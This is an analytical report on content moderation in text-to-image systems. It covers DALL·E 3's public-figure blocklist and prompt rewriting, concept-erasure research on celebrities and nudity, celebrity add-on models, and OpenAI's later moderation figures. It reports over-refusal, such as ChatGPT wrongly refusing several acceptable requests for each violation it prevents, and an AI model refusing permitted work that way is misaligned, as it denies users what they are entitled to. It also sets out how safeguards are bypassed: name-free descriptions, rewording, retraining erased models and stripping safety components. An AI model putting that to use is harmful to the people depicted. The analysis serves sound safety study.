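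In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested the rewriting from outside. Every week from August to November 2024, they sent the same 400 prompts to DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API, which returns the rewritten prompt along with the image. Each prompt described a news photograph and named at least one of eight American politicians. After rewriting, only 1% of the prompts still contained a politician's name, and in most of those, J.D. Vance had become an unspecified man whose first name was Vance.

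The service also blocked 17% of the requests, but inconsistently. When it blocked a prompt, it blocked a lightly reworded version only 25% of the time. Greene and colleagues suspect that prompt rewriting caused this, since it changed the text the image model received. They did not check whose faces appeared in the images, so the 1% figure measures how often names survived the rewriting, not how often likenesses appeared.

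The last layer was an output classifier that looked for public figures in the finished image and removed any it found. It was the only layer that examined the picture itself. OpenAI explained in detail how it built a separate classifier for sexual images, but not how the public figure classifier recognized people.

Harm-based checks ran alongside these layers. A classifier screened users' messages for policy violations, and the sexual image classifier examined every picture.

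### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested an early version with a small group of users, who made more than 100,000 requests. Fewer than 2.6% of the requests produced public figures, resulting in about 3,500 such images. In response, OpenAI added refusals by ChatGPT, extended the blocklist of public figures and introduced the output classifier.

The company then ran two tests. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures. A classifier checked each image for a face, GPT-4 tried to identify the person, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's.

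The 2.5% is surprisingly low, because OpenAI also reported that the early version could reliably draw public figures on request. The early version probably already had some safeguards, such as prompt rewriting. If so, the test compared weaker safeguards with stronger ones, and is weak evidence of what the model would have done without any. If each prompt produced one image, finding no public figures in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

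The second test used 500 prompts from the trial, all of which OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. These were harder to catch because real users had asked for public figures less explicitly than GPT-4 did.

| Result for the launch version | Share of the 500 harder prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused, for example because of the output classifier | 29.0% |
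| Image without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Image with a public figure | 0.7% |

ChatGPT let about two thirds of these prompts through, and the image component then refused 44% of those it received, so refusals by the chat model alone would clearly not have been enough. The 0.7% is a share of all prompts, including those that produced no image. About 1.9% of the images that users would have received showed a public figure. OpenAI gave no result for the early version on these prompts, so it is unclear how much the new safeguards helped.

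### What OpenAI did not measure

OpenAI did not report how many of the refused requests were harmless. Under an entity-based rule, refusing a harmless picture of Kim counts as a success, so the company could evaluate its policy without counting the harmless requests. Some of the refused prompts may not have been requests for a public figure, and refusing those would have been a mistake under OpenAI's own policy.

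OpenAI (2024) estimates that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 US election. The company presented these refusals as a measure against deepfakes. Some of the requests may well have been attempts to deceive voters, but others were probably for birthday cards and cartoons, and the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

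The closest outside evidence concerns private information rather than public figures specifically. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 93% of harmful prompts about individuals' privacy and 88% of harmless prompts that resembled them, such as a request for James Bond's driving record, so it barely distinguished between the two.

The system card also doesn't define "public figure", and OpenAI later described the rule more broadly, as a ban on images of "real people, including candidates". In the tests, GPT-4 both wrote the synthetic prompts and identified the faces. Someone famous only in one region or profession could have been missing from the prompts, and GPT-4 might not have recognized them in an image. The zero is most convincing for people famous enough for GPT-4 to name in prompts and recognize in images.

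Less famous people had some protection anyway, because the model was less likely to produce a good likeness of them. Alper and colleagues tested four models, and all of them tended to draw better likenesses of more famous people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. DALL·E 3 was not among those models, but it probably had a similar limitation. Users also couldn't supply a photo of a classmate. The standard objection to lists, that they leave out private individuals, was therefore weaker for DALL·E 3 than for later systems that accept photos.

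### Public figures without their names

OpenAI's testers found that public figures could appear even when no name reached the image model. This could happen when a user hinted at someone through associated details, or when the user had not asked for a public figure at all.

Hints work because image models learn from captioned pictures. If certain words often appear in captions for pictures of one person, those words can lead the model to draw that person's face, even without the name. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position* with about 300 descriptions of well-known people that left out their names. DALL·E 3 produced a match for 51% of politicians, 42% of actors and 18% of singers. Midjourney, a rival service, did so for 72%, 80% and 54%. The researchers attributed much of the difference to OpenAI's stricter privacy policies, and noted that DALL·E often drew a fictitious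 person who fitted part of the description.

These rates are much higher than OpenAI's 0.7%, but the two tests are not comparable. Yang and colleagues wrote descriptions meant to identify one person, and they included historical figures such as George Washington, whom OpenAI may not have wanted to block. Their matching method is also questionable for Washington, Isaac Newton and the eighth-century poet Li Bai, because it compared each image with five "authentic photographs" and all three men died before photography existed.

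Rewriting has the same problem, because it removes the name and leaves the other clues. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, imitated DALL·E's rewriting on an open image model, using the names of 50 copyrighted characters. The model drew about 30 recognizable characters from the original prompts and still drew about 14 after GPT-4 rewrote them. GPT-4's rewrite of a request for Mario left out his name but described his mustache, red cap and blue overalls. The unsuccessful rewrites contained more of the words that often appear with the character's name in image captions. Real people seldom have such a fixed costume, so rewriting probably works better for them.

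He and colleagues reduced the number further by also giving the model a *negative prompt*, a list of things to avoid. Adding the character's name to that list cut the number from 14 to about 8, and adding associated words cut it to about 4. Using the name this way works better than deleting it, but the system first has to work out who the user means.

The second failure was that public figures occasionally appeared in OpenAI's trial when nobody had explicitly requested them by name. OpenAI gives the Kim example in its discussion of this problem, which suggests that the early model may sometimes have drawn Kim even after ChatGPT removed his name.

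Private people can appear in the same way. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) showed that *Stable Diffusion*, an older open image model, produced identifiable people when prompted for everyday products such as T-shirts. The model had probably memorized shop photos, including the people wearing the shirts. A user who asked for a T-shirt would assume that the person in the picture was invented. A classifier for public figures would not help, because the person was not a public figure.

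In these cases, refusing penalizes a user who did nothing wrong, and drawing a different face would be better. OpenAI took a similar approach to unintended sexual content. When its classifier flagged an image, the system reran the prompt and steered the model away from whatever had triggered the classifier. The company did not describe doing this for public figures.

### From matching names to matching faces

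A blocklist cannot catch either failure because there is no name to match. A better text check might catch some hints, but it cannot catch a face that the model adds on its own. To enforce the rule in such cases, the system has to identify who is in the finished picture.

A common method uses a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists. Let e be the embedding of the generated face and r₁ to r_N the embeddings of N protected people, all scaled to length one. The similarity between the generated face and person j is the product e · rⱼ, which is higher when the faces are more alike. The system blocks the image if

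max(e · r₁, …, e · r_N) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the company chooses. OpenAI may have used a different method, such as a classifier trained directly on photos of public figures. It would still have needed photos of the people it wanted to protect and some cutoff for deciding when a face was close enough.

Reference photos are harder to collect than names. Alper and colleagues started with about 2,000 people from English Wikipedia, and only 1,269 had a freely licensed photo in which software could find and align a face. A company could pay for more photos or ask people to provide their own, but some may not want to, perhaps especially those who worry most about misuse of their face.

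A low threshold for a match blocks invented people who happen to look like someone on the list, but a high one lets through imperfect likenesses that viewers would still recognize. False matches also become more common as the list grows, because each new entry is another chance of one. Suppose, hypothetically, that an invented face wrongly matches any given person once in a million comparisons. If the errors are independent, a list of 1,000 people would block about 0.1% of invented faces. A list of 190,000, roughly the number of biographical entries from which Alper and colleagues drew their sample, would block 1 − 0.999999¹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 17%. List size has the same effect on lists of protected voices.

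A threshold also depends on the software that produces the scores. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier study that used five face recognition models to look for real people among 69,372 generated faces. The models did not all find the same matches, so a company that changes its face recognition software would have to set the threshold again.

The scores are also less reliable for some groups. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely generated faces resembled 100 celebrities, and compared the ratings with the software's similarity scores. The correlation was 0.74 for white celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities, and it was lower for women than for men. The samples are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a single threshold would probably lead to more mistakes for the groups with low correlations.

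Someone has to keep the list of public figures current by adding people as they become famous and replacing their photos as they age or change their appearance. Someone also has to decide who belongs on the list, a judgment OpenAI later said it wanted to avoid.

Face matching solves the problem of telling apart people who share a name, such as the many David Mayers. The basketball player Michael Jordan and the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, for example, are easy to distinguish by face. But face matching can confuse people who look alike, and it can miss someone whose face is hidden or distorted but whom viewers could identify from a tattoo or a haircut.

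### The list of living artists

OpenAI used a similar design for artists. In its launch announcement, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, the company promised to limit images in the style of living artists. It made ChatGPT refuse such requests and kept a blocklist of living artists' names.

A list of names can catch many requests of this kind, because users often name artists. *Stylebreeder* (2024), a study of images and prompts from an online art community, found the name of the Russian illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov in 208,000 prompts. The researchers let artists opt out of having their styles replicated on the project's website. OpenAI's list covered living artists whether or not they had asked to be on it.

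But users can also ask for a style by describing it instead of naming the artist. The Decoder reported that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to replace the names of artists from the last 100 years with adjectives describing their style. With public figures, the safeguard fails if a description still produces the right face, yet OpenAI had ChatGPT itself write the descriptions of artists' styles. This makes sense as a way to avoid using the artist's name, but a good description would partly defeat any aim of stopping the model from imitating the artist's work.

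The two versions of the rule also covered different artists. OpenAI illustrated its policy with a cat inspired by Picasso, who died in 1973 and so was not a living artist, but the instructions reported by The Decoder would have covered him.

A finished picture is harder to check for an artist's style than for a person's face, because different artists can share a style. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) trained a classifier to recognize artists from their work, and found that artists in the same genre can be extremely similar. The classifier could not distinguish the work of the painter Jamie Wyeth from that of his father, Andrew. Andrew died in 2009, but Jamie was alive when DALL·E 3 came out, so a blocklist of living artists would stop a request that named Jamie and allow one that named Andrew, even if the resulting pictures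 looked the same.

A name in a prompt can also have too little effect to justify a refusal. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) reports that in two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, adding an artist's name often made little or no difference to the image's style. A blocklist of artist names on such a model would block many requests that could not have produced an imitation.

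## Erasing celebrities and erasing nudity from the same image model

OpenAI's safeguards left DALL·E 3 able to draw politicians and tried to catch requests for those pictures and the pictures themselves. *Concept erasure* instead changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model can no longer depict a chosen subject. Researchers have used the same erasure methods on lists of celebrities and on nudity, so their results are close to a controlled comparison between a rule about people and a rule about harm.

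### How a prompt steers the picture

A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The prompt determines which picture emerges. A text encoder turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers like those used to match faces, and the embeddings influence the picture through a mechanism called *cross-attention*. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe it in terms of queries, keys and values:

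- Each region of the unfinished picture produces a query q, which represents what the region looks like so far.
- Each word, with embedding c, produces a key k = Wₖc and a value v = Wᵥc. Wₖ and Wᵥ are matrices of learned weights.
- The model compares each query with every key. The better a word's key matches a region, the more of that word's value goes into the region.

With the prompt "Bill Clinton on a beach", the regions becoming a face mostly receive the value of the name, and the regions below receive the value of "beach". A word's key therefore controls where in the image the word acts, and its value controls what it adds there. Changing Wₖ and Wᵥ can make the name add something else, such as the features of an unspecified man.

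### Redirecting one concept and preserving others

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), needs two lists. E contains the concepts to erase, each with a replacement, and P contains the concepts to preserve. Let W₀ be the original matrix (Wₖ or Wᵥ), cᵢ the embedding of a concept to erase, gᵢ the embedding of its replacement, and pⱼ the embedding of a concept to preserve. UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimizes

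Σ ‖Wcᵢ − W₀gᵢ‖² + Σ ‖Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ‖²

where the first sum runs over E and the second over P. The first sum is small when the new matrix treats each erased concept as the old matrix treated its replacement. The second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same output as before. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version with a third term, which also helps to preserve other concepts and guarantees that the problem has a computable solution.

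The solution is a single formula, so the edit needs no training and takes less than a minute:

W = (Σ W₀gᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The same formula can erase a person or a kind of harm, and only the lists change. Gandikota and colleagues erased an artist's name by redirecting it to the word "art", and nudity by redirecting it to an empty prompt.

To see what can go wrong, suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the matrix, W₀ = (2, 1), turns them into a single number. The edit should change the output for person A to 0, which is the output for a generic person.

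| | Embedding | Original output | After the edit, preserving only B | After the edit, preserving B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A (erased) | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Person B | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.78 |
| Person C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.93 | 2.31 |

If the preserve list contains only B, the edit works perfectly for A and B but changes C, who is on neither list. If C is added to the preserve list, no edit can meet all three requirements exactly, so the formula finds a compromise that is slightly wrong for everyone. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so an edit can meet many more requirements exactly, but long lists exceed that limit too.

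Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *SPEED* that UCE's error on preserved concepts cannot reach zero. Their method considers only edits that leave the preserved concepts unchanged. A long list of preserved concepts would rule out almost every edit, so they drop from the list those that the edit would barely affect anyway.

### One hundred celebrities and 4,703 prompts

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the celebrity test that later researchers adopted. They chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw recognizably, erased 100 from the model, and kept the other 100 as a control group. They then requested pictures of both groups by name and ran the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face classifier, on the results.

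The researchers erased four terms for nudity: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". They then generated images from 4,703 prompts in I2P, a public collection for testing whether models generate inappropriate images, and counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector.

MACE starts with a formula like UCE's but applies it to the words around the celebrity's name, because each word's embedding includes information from neighboring words. In "photo of Bill Clinton", for example, the embedding of "photo" contains some information about Clinton. MACE then trains a small set of extra weights for each celebrity and merges all 100 sets into the model. It concentrates this training on the later steps of image generation, when a vague face turns into a particular person, so that erasing Bill Clinton does less damage to the model's images of Bill Murray.

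Two later methods were also tested on both celebrities and nudity. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to generate weight changes for each prompt. The changes are close to zero if the prompt is unrelated to anything on the erase list. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adapts erasure to video, where an erased concept can disappear from most of a clip but return for a few frames. Its celebrity test erased 30 celebrities and kept 10 as a control.

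The table shows results before and after each edit. UCE's celebrity results come from tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, and its nudity result comes from Lu and colleagues.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognized | Control celebrities recognized | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 90.18% → 0% | 89.66% → 20.92% | 743 → 182 detections |
| MACE | 96.48% → 4.31% | 93.88% → 84.56% | 743 → 111 detections |
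| UnHype | 0.46% after | 86.35% after | 743 → 8 detections |
| FADE (video) | 6.4% after | 90.8% → 86.1% | 84% → 19% of frames |

SPEED did about as well as MACE on celebrities, with 5.87% of the erased group and 85.54% of the control group still recognized. It took 5 seconds, compared with about half an hour for MACE.

### Which target disappears more completely

Names appear to be easier to erase than nudity. MACE removed about 96% of recognizable celebrities but 85% of nudity detections. After FADE's edit, 6.4% of the erased celebrities were still recognizable, while a nudity detector still flagged 19% of frames. UnHype nearly eliminated both. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found a similar pattern outside safety: many methods succeeded with proper nouns but sometimes had difficulty with common nouns such as "cat" and "dog". Nudity may be harder to erase because a model can produce it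 from many poses, settings and words, while a name refers to one person. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), a study of video models, calls nudity "deeply entangled with human structure".

But the celebrity test was also easier, because it used the exact names the researchers had erased, while the nudity test used thousands of varied prompts after they had edited four terms. Lu and colleagues tested synonyms mainly for objects, because people's names rarely have precise synonyms. DALL·E 3 often produced the right face from a description of a politician that left out the name, and such descriptions might also work on a model with erased names.

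The nudity count has a different weakness, because NudeNet also counts armpits, bellies and feet. These made up 381 of the 743 detections for the original model. If only buttocks, genitals and female breasts count, MACE reduced detections by 92%, from 320 to 27, which is much closer to its result for celebrities.

The total number of detections can fall while detections of more serious nudity rise. *ScaleErasure* (2026) tested several methods on a newer type of image model that builds a picture from coarse to fine. UCE cut total detections from 1,042 to 646, mostly by removing armpits, but detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303 and of genitals from 3 to 22. A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the edit made the model safer. *ScaleErasure*'s own method, which intervenes while the model is generating an image, reduced the total to 182 and detections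 of female breasts to 33.

Neither celebrity erasure nor nudity erasure carries over easily to a new medium. Li, Deng and colleagues applied four image methods, including UCE and MACE, to a video model to erase ordinary objects, and none removed more than a third of the objects.

### What else the edits damage

UCE's seemingly perfect result for celebrities is misleading, because only about a fifth of those in the control group remained recognizable. The damage extended well beyond celebrities, as the score for how well pictures matched everyday captions fell by about half in the same test, from 26.53 to 13.49. The model's failure to draw Bill Clinton could therefore result from a general failure to draw what users ask for.

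The numbers for UCE vary between studies. Wójcik and colleagues report that 20.41% of erased celebrities and 33.28% of the control group were still recognizable, so UCE's settings or the test setup must matter a great deal. The length of the preserve list probably matters too. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists while preserving 900 others, image quality hardly changed, but it collapsed once they erased 500.

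Damage that grows with the list is a serious problem for an entity-based rule, because there are always more people to add. Companies would also have to add them over time, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) notes that formula-based edits tend to degrade image quality when requests arrive one after another. Newer methods can handle longer lists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that makes more than 1,000 changes at once, still fewer than the 1,269 public figures in Alper and colleagues' test of likenesses.

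Erasing nudity is a much smaller change, and the standard measures show little general damage. With UCE, the caption score in Gandikota and colleagues' test fell only from 31.32 to 31.26. With UnHype, it rose slightly. These measures rely on everyday captions, which seldom mention content close to nudity, such as medical drawings, so they could miss damage to it. A model that could no longer make medical drawings would have over-refusal built into its weights. Erasing a celebrity always builds in over-refusal, because it removes harmless pictures of that person too.

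The researchers count it as a success that about 86% of the control celebrities, who were not on the erase list, remained recognizable after the best edits. But this also means that people can still use the model to make fake pictures of them. The list does not protect private people either, because the model never learned their faces and has nothing to erase. Removing nudity protects listed and unlisted people equally, but only from sexual images. It would not prevent a fake photograph of a candidate in a hospital bed, which erasing the candidate would make harder to produce.

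A rule against combining two concepts is difficult to write into weights. A model that can draw a particular person and can also draw nudity may be able to combine them, even if it has never seen them together. The edit also applies to every user, so it cannot make an exception for someone who has consented.

### What survives once the weights are public

Concept erasure matters most for open models, because people who download a model can switch off its safety checks. A company that runs its own image service can check every prompt and picture. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that replaced unsafe images with black ones, but Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily disable it. Filtering the training data is harder to undo but may achieve little. Lu and colleagues counted 586 nudity detections in their test of Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had retrained the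 model on data filtered for explicit content, compared with 743 for version 1.4.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a user with the weights can detach a separate safety component, just as they can a filter. UnHype had the best results in the table, but it depends on a second network, so a user with the files could run the original model without it. Kumar and colleagues therefore replace a layer that the model needs to read the prompt. They tested this on newer models such as Flux, with artistic styles and objects rather than celebrities.

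Even when an edit is part of the weights, users can often recover the erased concept, sometimes by accident. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used UCE to erase guns from a model and then trained it further on four pictures of a dog. Prompts designed to defeat the erasure succeeded 36% of the time before this training and 42% to 56% of the time afterward, depending on the training method. The researchers add that no existing weight-editing method offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

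To make a fake nude of a real person, a model must be able to draw both nudity and that person. An entity-based edit removes the person, but a user with some photos can teach the model that face again. Someone who wants pictures of a classmate has to teach the model a new face anyway, so the edit adds no obstacle. A harm-based edit removes nudity, which at first protects everyone. But a user who restores nudity can share the modified model, and others can then use it against any victim. Undoing a list of 100 celebrities takes up to 100 separate efforts, while undoing the nudity edit may take one.

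### Add-on models of real people

Adding a face to an image model is easy, and this is well documented. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examined Civitai and Hugging Face, two large sites that host open models. Most of the add-ons it found were LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that teach a model a new subject without retraining all of it. MACE uses LoRAs too, but to erase people.

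On Civitai, the researchers found 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers also manually reviewed popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on both sites and identified 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% of whom were women. Not all of the subjects were famous. One woman depicted by a model tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone could make such a model with as few as 20 photos, in about 15 minutes, on a consumer-grade computer with a powerful graphics card.

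Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not measure how many people used the models for sexual pictures. The labels suggest that many did. About 5,000 of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and some creators mentioned that their models tended to produce nudity.

Restoring nudity would be even easier, because ready-made models for sexual content were already popular. In the Hugging Face sample, 222 models advertised for sexual content had about 700,000 downloads a month, roughly nine times as many as the models of real people.

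These figures suggest that neither rule is likely to hold if it is enforced only in the model's weights. The remaining options are to control the people who make the images, through laws on sexual deepfakes, and the sites that distribute the add-ons. In late 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, which amounts to opt-in consent. Civitai at the time combined the two kinds of rule by prohibiting depictions of real people in "any mature or suggestive context", and it had an opt-out procedure for people who wanted their likeness removed.

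Civitai's rule covered the pictures on its pages rather than what a model could produce once downloaded. A creator could therefore comply by advertising a model with pictures of clothed people. Hugging Face's rule had no such gap, but the researchers still found 197 models of real people there, with no mention of consent in any description. They found 1,884 in the Civitai sample. The stricter rule may explain part of the difference, although Civitai also catered more to people who make images.

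Enforcement seems to have mattered at least as much as wording. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models on either site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. They suggested that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person and ban repeat offenders. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai.

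## ChatGPT images since 2025: one set of harm rules and an opt-out list

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into GPT-4o, and dropped DALL·E 3's ban on images of public figures. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could now request pictures of adult public figures, under the same safeguards that OpenAI already applied to edits of uploaded realistic photos of any person. Public figures who objected could join an opt-out list.

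The new model's abilities probably explain part of this change. Unlike DALL·E 3, the new generator accepted pictures, so a user could upload a photo of a classmate and edit it. OpenAI therefore needed rules about the content of such edits, and it could apply the same rules to images of a senator.

### Public figures under everyone's rules

The safeguards cover violence, hateful imagery, instructions for illicit activities, erotic content and other areas. Within those limits, OpenAI hoped that pictures of public figures would be useful for education, history, satire and political speech. ChatGPT had once rewritten the request for a picture of Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele to leave Kim out, but that picture was now acceptable in principle.

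However, in its launch announcement, reposted by Diffus, OpenAI promised tighter restrictions on images involving real people, especially on nudity and graphic violence. The rule therefore combines the type of harm with who is in the picture, and its threshold for refusal is lower for real people than for invented ones.

Joanne Jang defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang's main complaint was that companies usually expect small everyday benefits, such as better memes, to outweigh hypothetical disasters, such as someone using a meme to hurt people. It is also easy to overlook what a ban prevents, because nobody sees the jokes and lessons that people never get to make. Jang wanted the rules to apply equally to everyone, whatever their status, and did not think that employees of AI companies should decide what others may create.

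In one of Jang's examples, the earlier model, without clear guidelines, had refused requests such as making an ordinary person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. OpenAI asked its staff to separate their own discomfort from the potential for real-world harm.

Competition may have mattered too. The Decoder noted that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI restricted images less, which put pressure on OpenAI to keep up.

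### The burden of opting out

Critics objected that the people the list was supposed to protect had to add themselves to it. Three days after the launch, BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) asked where the list was, how anyone could join it, and why OpenAI had not announced it before releasing the generator. Users were already making pictures of celebrities who had not had a chance to object. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians seemed either to have decided not to opt out or not to know they could.

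In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to join the opt-out list. By July 2025, OpenAI had an opt-out form, linked from its page *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). OpenAI does not say on that page how many people had used the form or whether the system matches their names, their faces or both.

The default matters because most people never respond. Suppose 400 of 1,000 public figures would rather not appear in ChatGPT's pictures, the other 600 don't mind, and one in ten people in each group tells OpenAI. With an opt-out list, 40 of the 400 would be protected, and users could depict the other 360 against their wishes. With opt-in consent, 60 of the 600 would give permission, and users couldn't make harmless pictures of the other 540. Any low response rate would have the same effect.

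A reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for people who are not public figures. OpenAI's policy page has a stricter rule that covers some of these cases: users may not edit an image of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. A user may therefore ask for a picture of a named senator with a ukulele, but may not add a ukulele to an uploaded photo of the senator without the senator's consent. A photo does not show whether the person in it has agreed, so in practice a private person, such as a classmate, depends on the harm tests and the uploader's honesty for protection.

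OpenAI admits that harm tests will miss some abuse of this kind, because users may find ways to bully someone that only the victim would recognize. The company lets people report such abuse afterward. Jang's example is making a person look heavier, which is a reasonable request from an illustrator but a cruel one from a classmate, although the pictures could be identical. A better image classifier would not distinguish these cases, but a rule requiring consent would if OpenAI could enforce it.

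### Children and living artists

Some rules still depended on who was involved, regardless of what the picture showed. OpenAI tried to block realistic images of public figures who were minors. At launch, it also prohibited editing uploaded photos of children, even for harmless changes such as a new background. Users could still create realistic pictures of invented children, subject to the harm rules. Jang said the company had chosen the safer option whenever a decision involved people under 18.

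The rule on uploads has no list of names, but it needs a classifier that can tell children from adults. OpenAI tested its classifier on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 realistic pictures of children and 919 of adults. The classifier recognized 97% of the children, but only 80% of the pictures it labeled as children showed one, and it labeled only 78% of the adults correctly. It rarely failed to detect a person, so it must have mistaken about a fifth of the adults for children.

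OpenAI had deliberately tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. This wrongly blocks more edits in ordinary use, because most uploads probably show adults. If 100 of 1,000 uploaded portraits showed children, the classifier would block edits to about 97 of those and about 180 of the 900 portraits of adults. That many mistakes may be acceptable for a rule that protects children.

The generator also refused to imitate the style of a living artist. OpenAI called this a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the tool. As with DALL·E 3, the rule covered only individuals. Studio styles were allowed, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across the internet within days. Ghibli's style is closely associated with its co-founder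 Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive, so a user who could not ask for Miyazaki's style could get much the same picture by naming the studio.

### Safety and over-refusal in 4o image generation

OpenAI described three layers of checks for the new generator. The chat model could refuse to start the image tool. If it went ahead, classifiers could block the prompt or an uploaded picture. Finally, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies examined the finished image.

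The company measured how often the system avoided producing images that broke the rules and how often it avoided refusing acceptable requests, both with and without refusals by the chat model. It used three sets of prompts: one from human red-teaming, one from automated red-teaming, and one of text prompts meant to reflect everyday use.

| Prompts | Checks | No violating image | No over-refusal |
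|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Prompt and output checks | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human red-teaming | The same, plus chat model refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated red-teaming | Prompt and output checks | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated red-teaming | The same, plus chat model refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Everyday scenarios | Prompt and output checks | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Everyday scenarios | The same, plus chat model refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

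On the human red-teaming data, adding refusals by the chat model reduced violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI does not specify whether both rates apply to the same number of prompts. If they do, the chat model wrongly refused about five acceptable requests for each violating image it prevented.

On everyday prompts, the chat model's refusals changed both rates by only 0.3 percentage points, so they inconvenienced few ordinary users but also prevented few violations. Surprisingly, these prompts had the highest share of violating images, about 7%, although nobody had written them to break the rules. OpenAI does not explain this. The three sets contain different requests, so the difference does not show that everyday use is riskier than red-teaming.

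The increase in over-refusal also varied by type of harm. On erotic content, over-refusal in the human red-teaming data rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. On violent, abusive and hateful images, it rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, while violations fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. OpenAI acknowledged that harmful graphic violence was hard to separate from violence in art or documentaries, and bullying from self-deprecating humor. It chose to be more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E.

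OpenAI did not report separate results for public figures, and it did not test the opt-out list. Its evidence supports the harm rules in general but does not show that they protect a senator as well as the old ban did.

### How Images 2.0 caught 658 of 685 violating images

Later models made it easier to produce a convincing fake of a real person. In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-Image-1.5, which kept a face more consistent through several edits. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that model warns that its greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones.

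OpenAI tested Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts written to produce violating images. An AI grader judged each resulting image ten times, and by consensus 685 of the 3,112 images violated the policy. OpenAI then measured how many of the 685 its prompt check and its image check would each have caught.

The image check caught 598 and the prompt check caught 529. Many of these were the same images:

- both checks caught 469
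- only the image check caught 129
- only the prompt check caught 60
- neither check caught 27

Together, the checks caught 658 of the 685 images, a recall of 96.1%. The prompt check is worth having because it caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed. But the two checks tended to miss the same images. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 20 instead of 27.

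Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image. This mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough examples.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
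| Caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Users would have received violating images at almost the same rate in both modes, even though the checks had lower recall in thinking mode, missing one in eight violating images instead of one in 25. The model generated fewer violating images in thinking mode, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions, a method it first used for text. The model responds to a harmful request with a harmless picture instead of drawing what the user asked for. It probably does this with the most obvious requests, which would leave the checks with harder cases.

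A model with higher recall can therefore still produce more violating images than one with lower recall. The share of all requests that end in a violating image is more informative, provided the prompts are the same.

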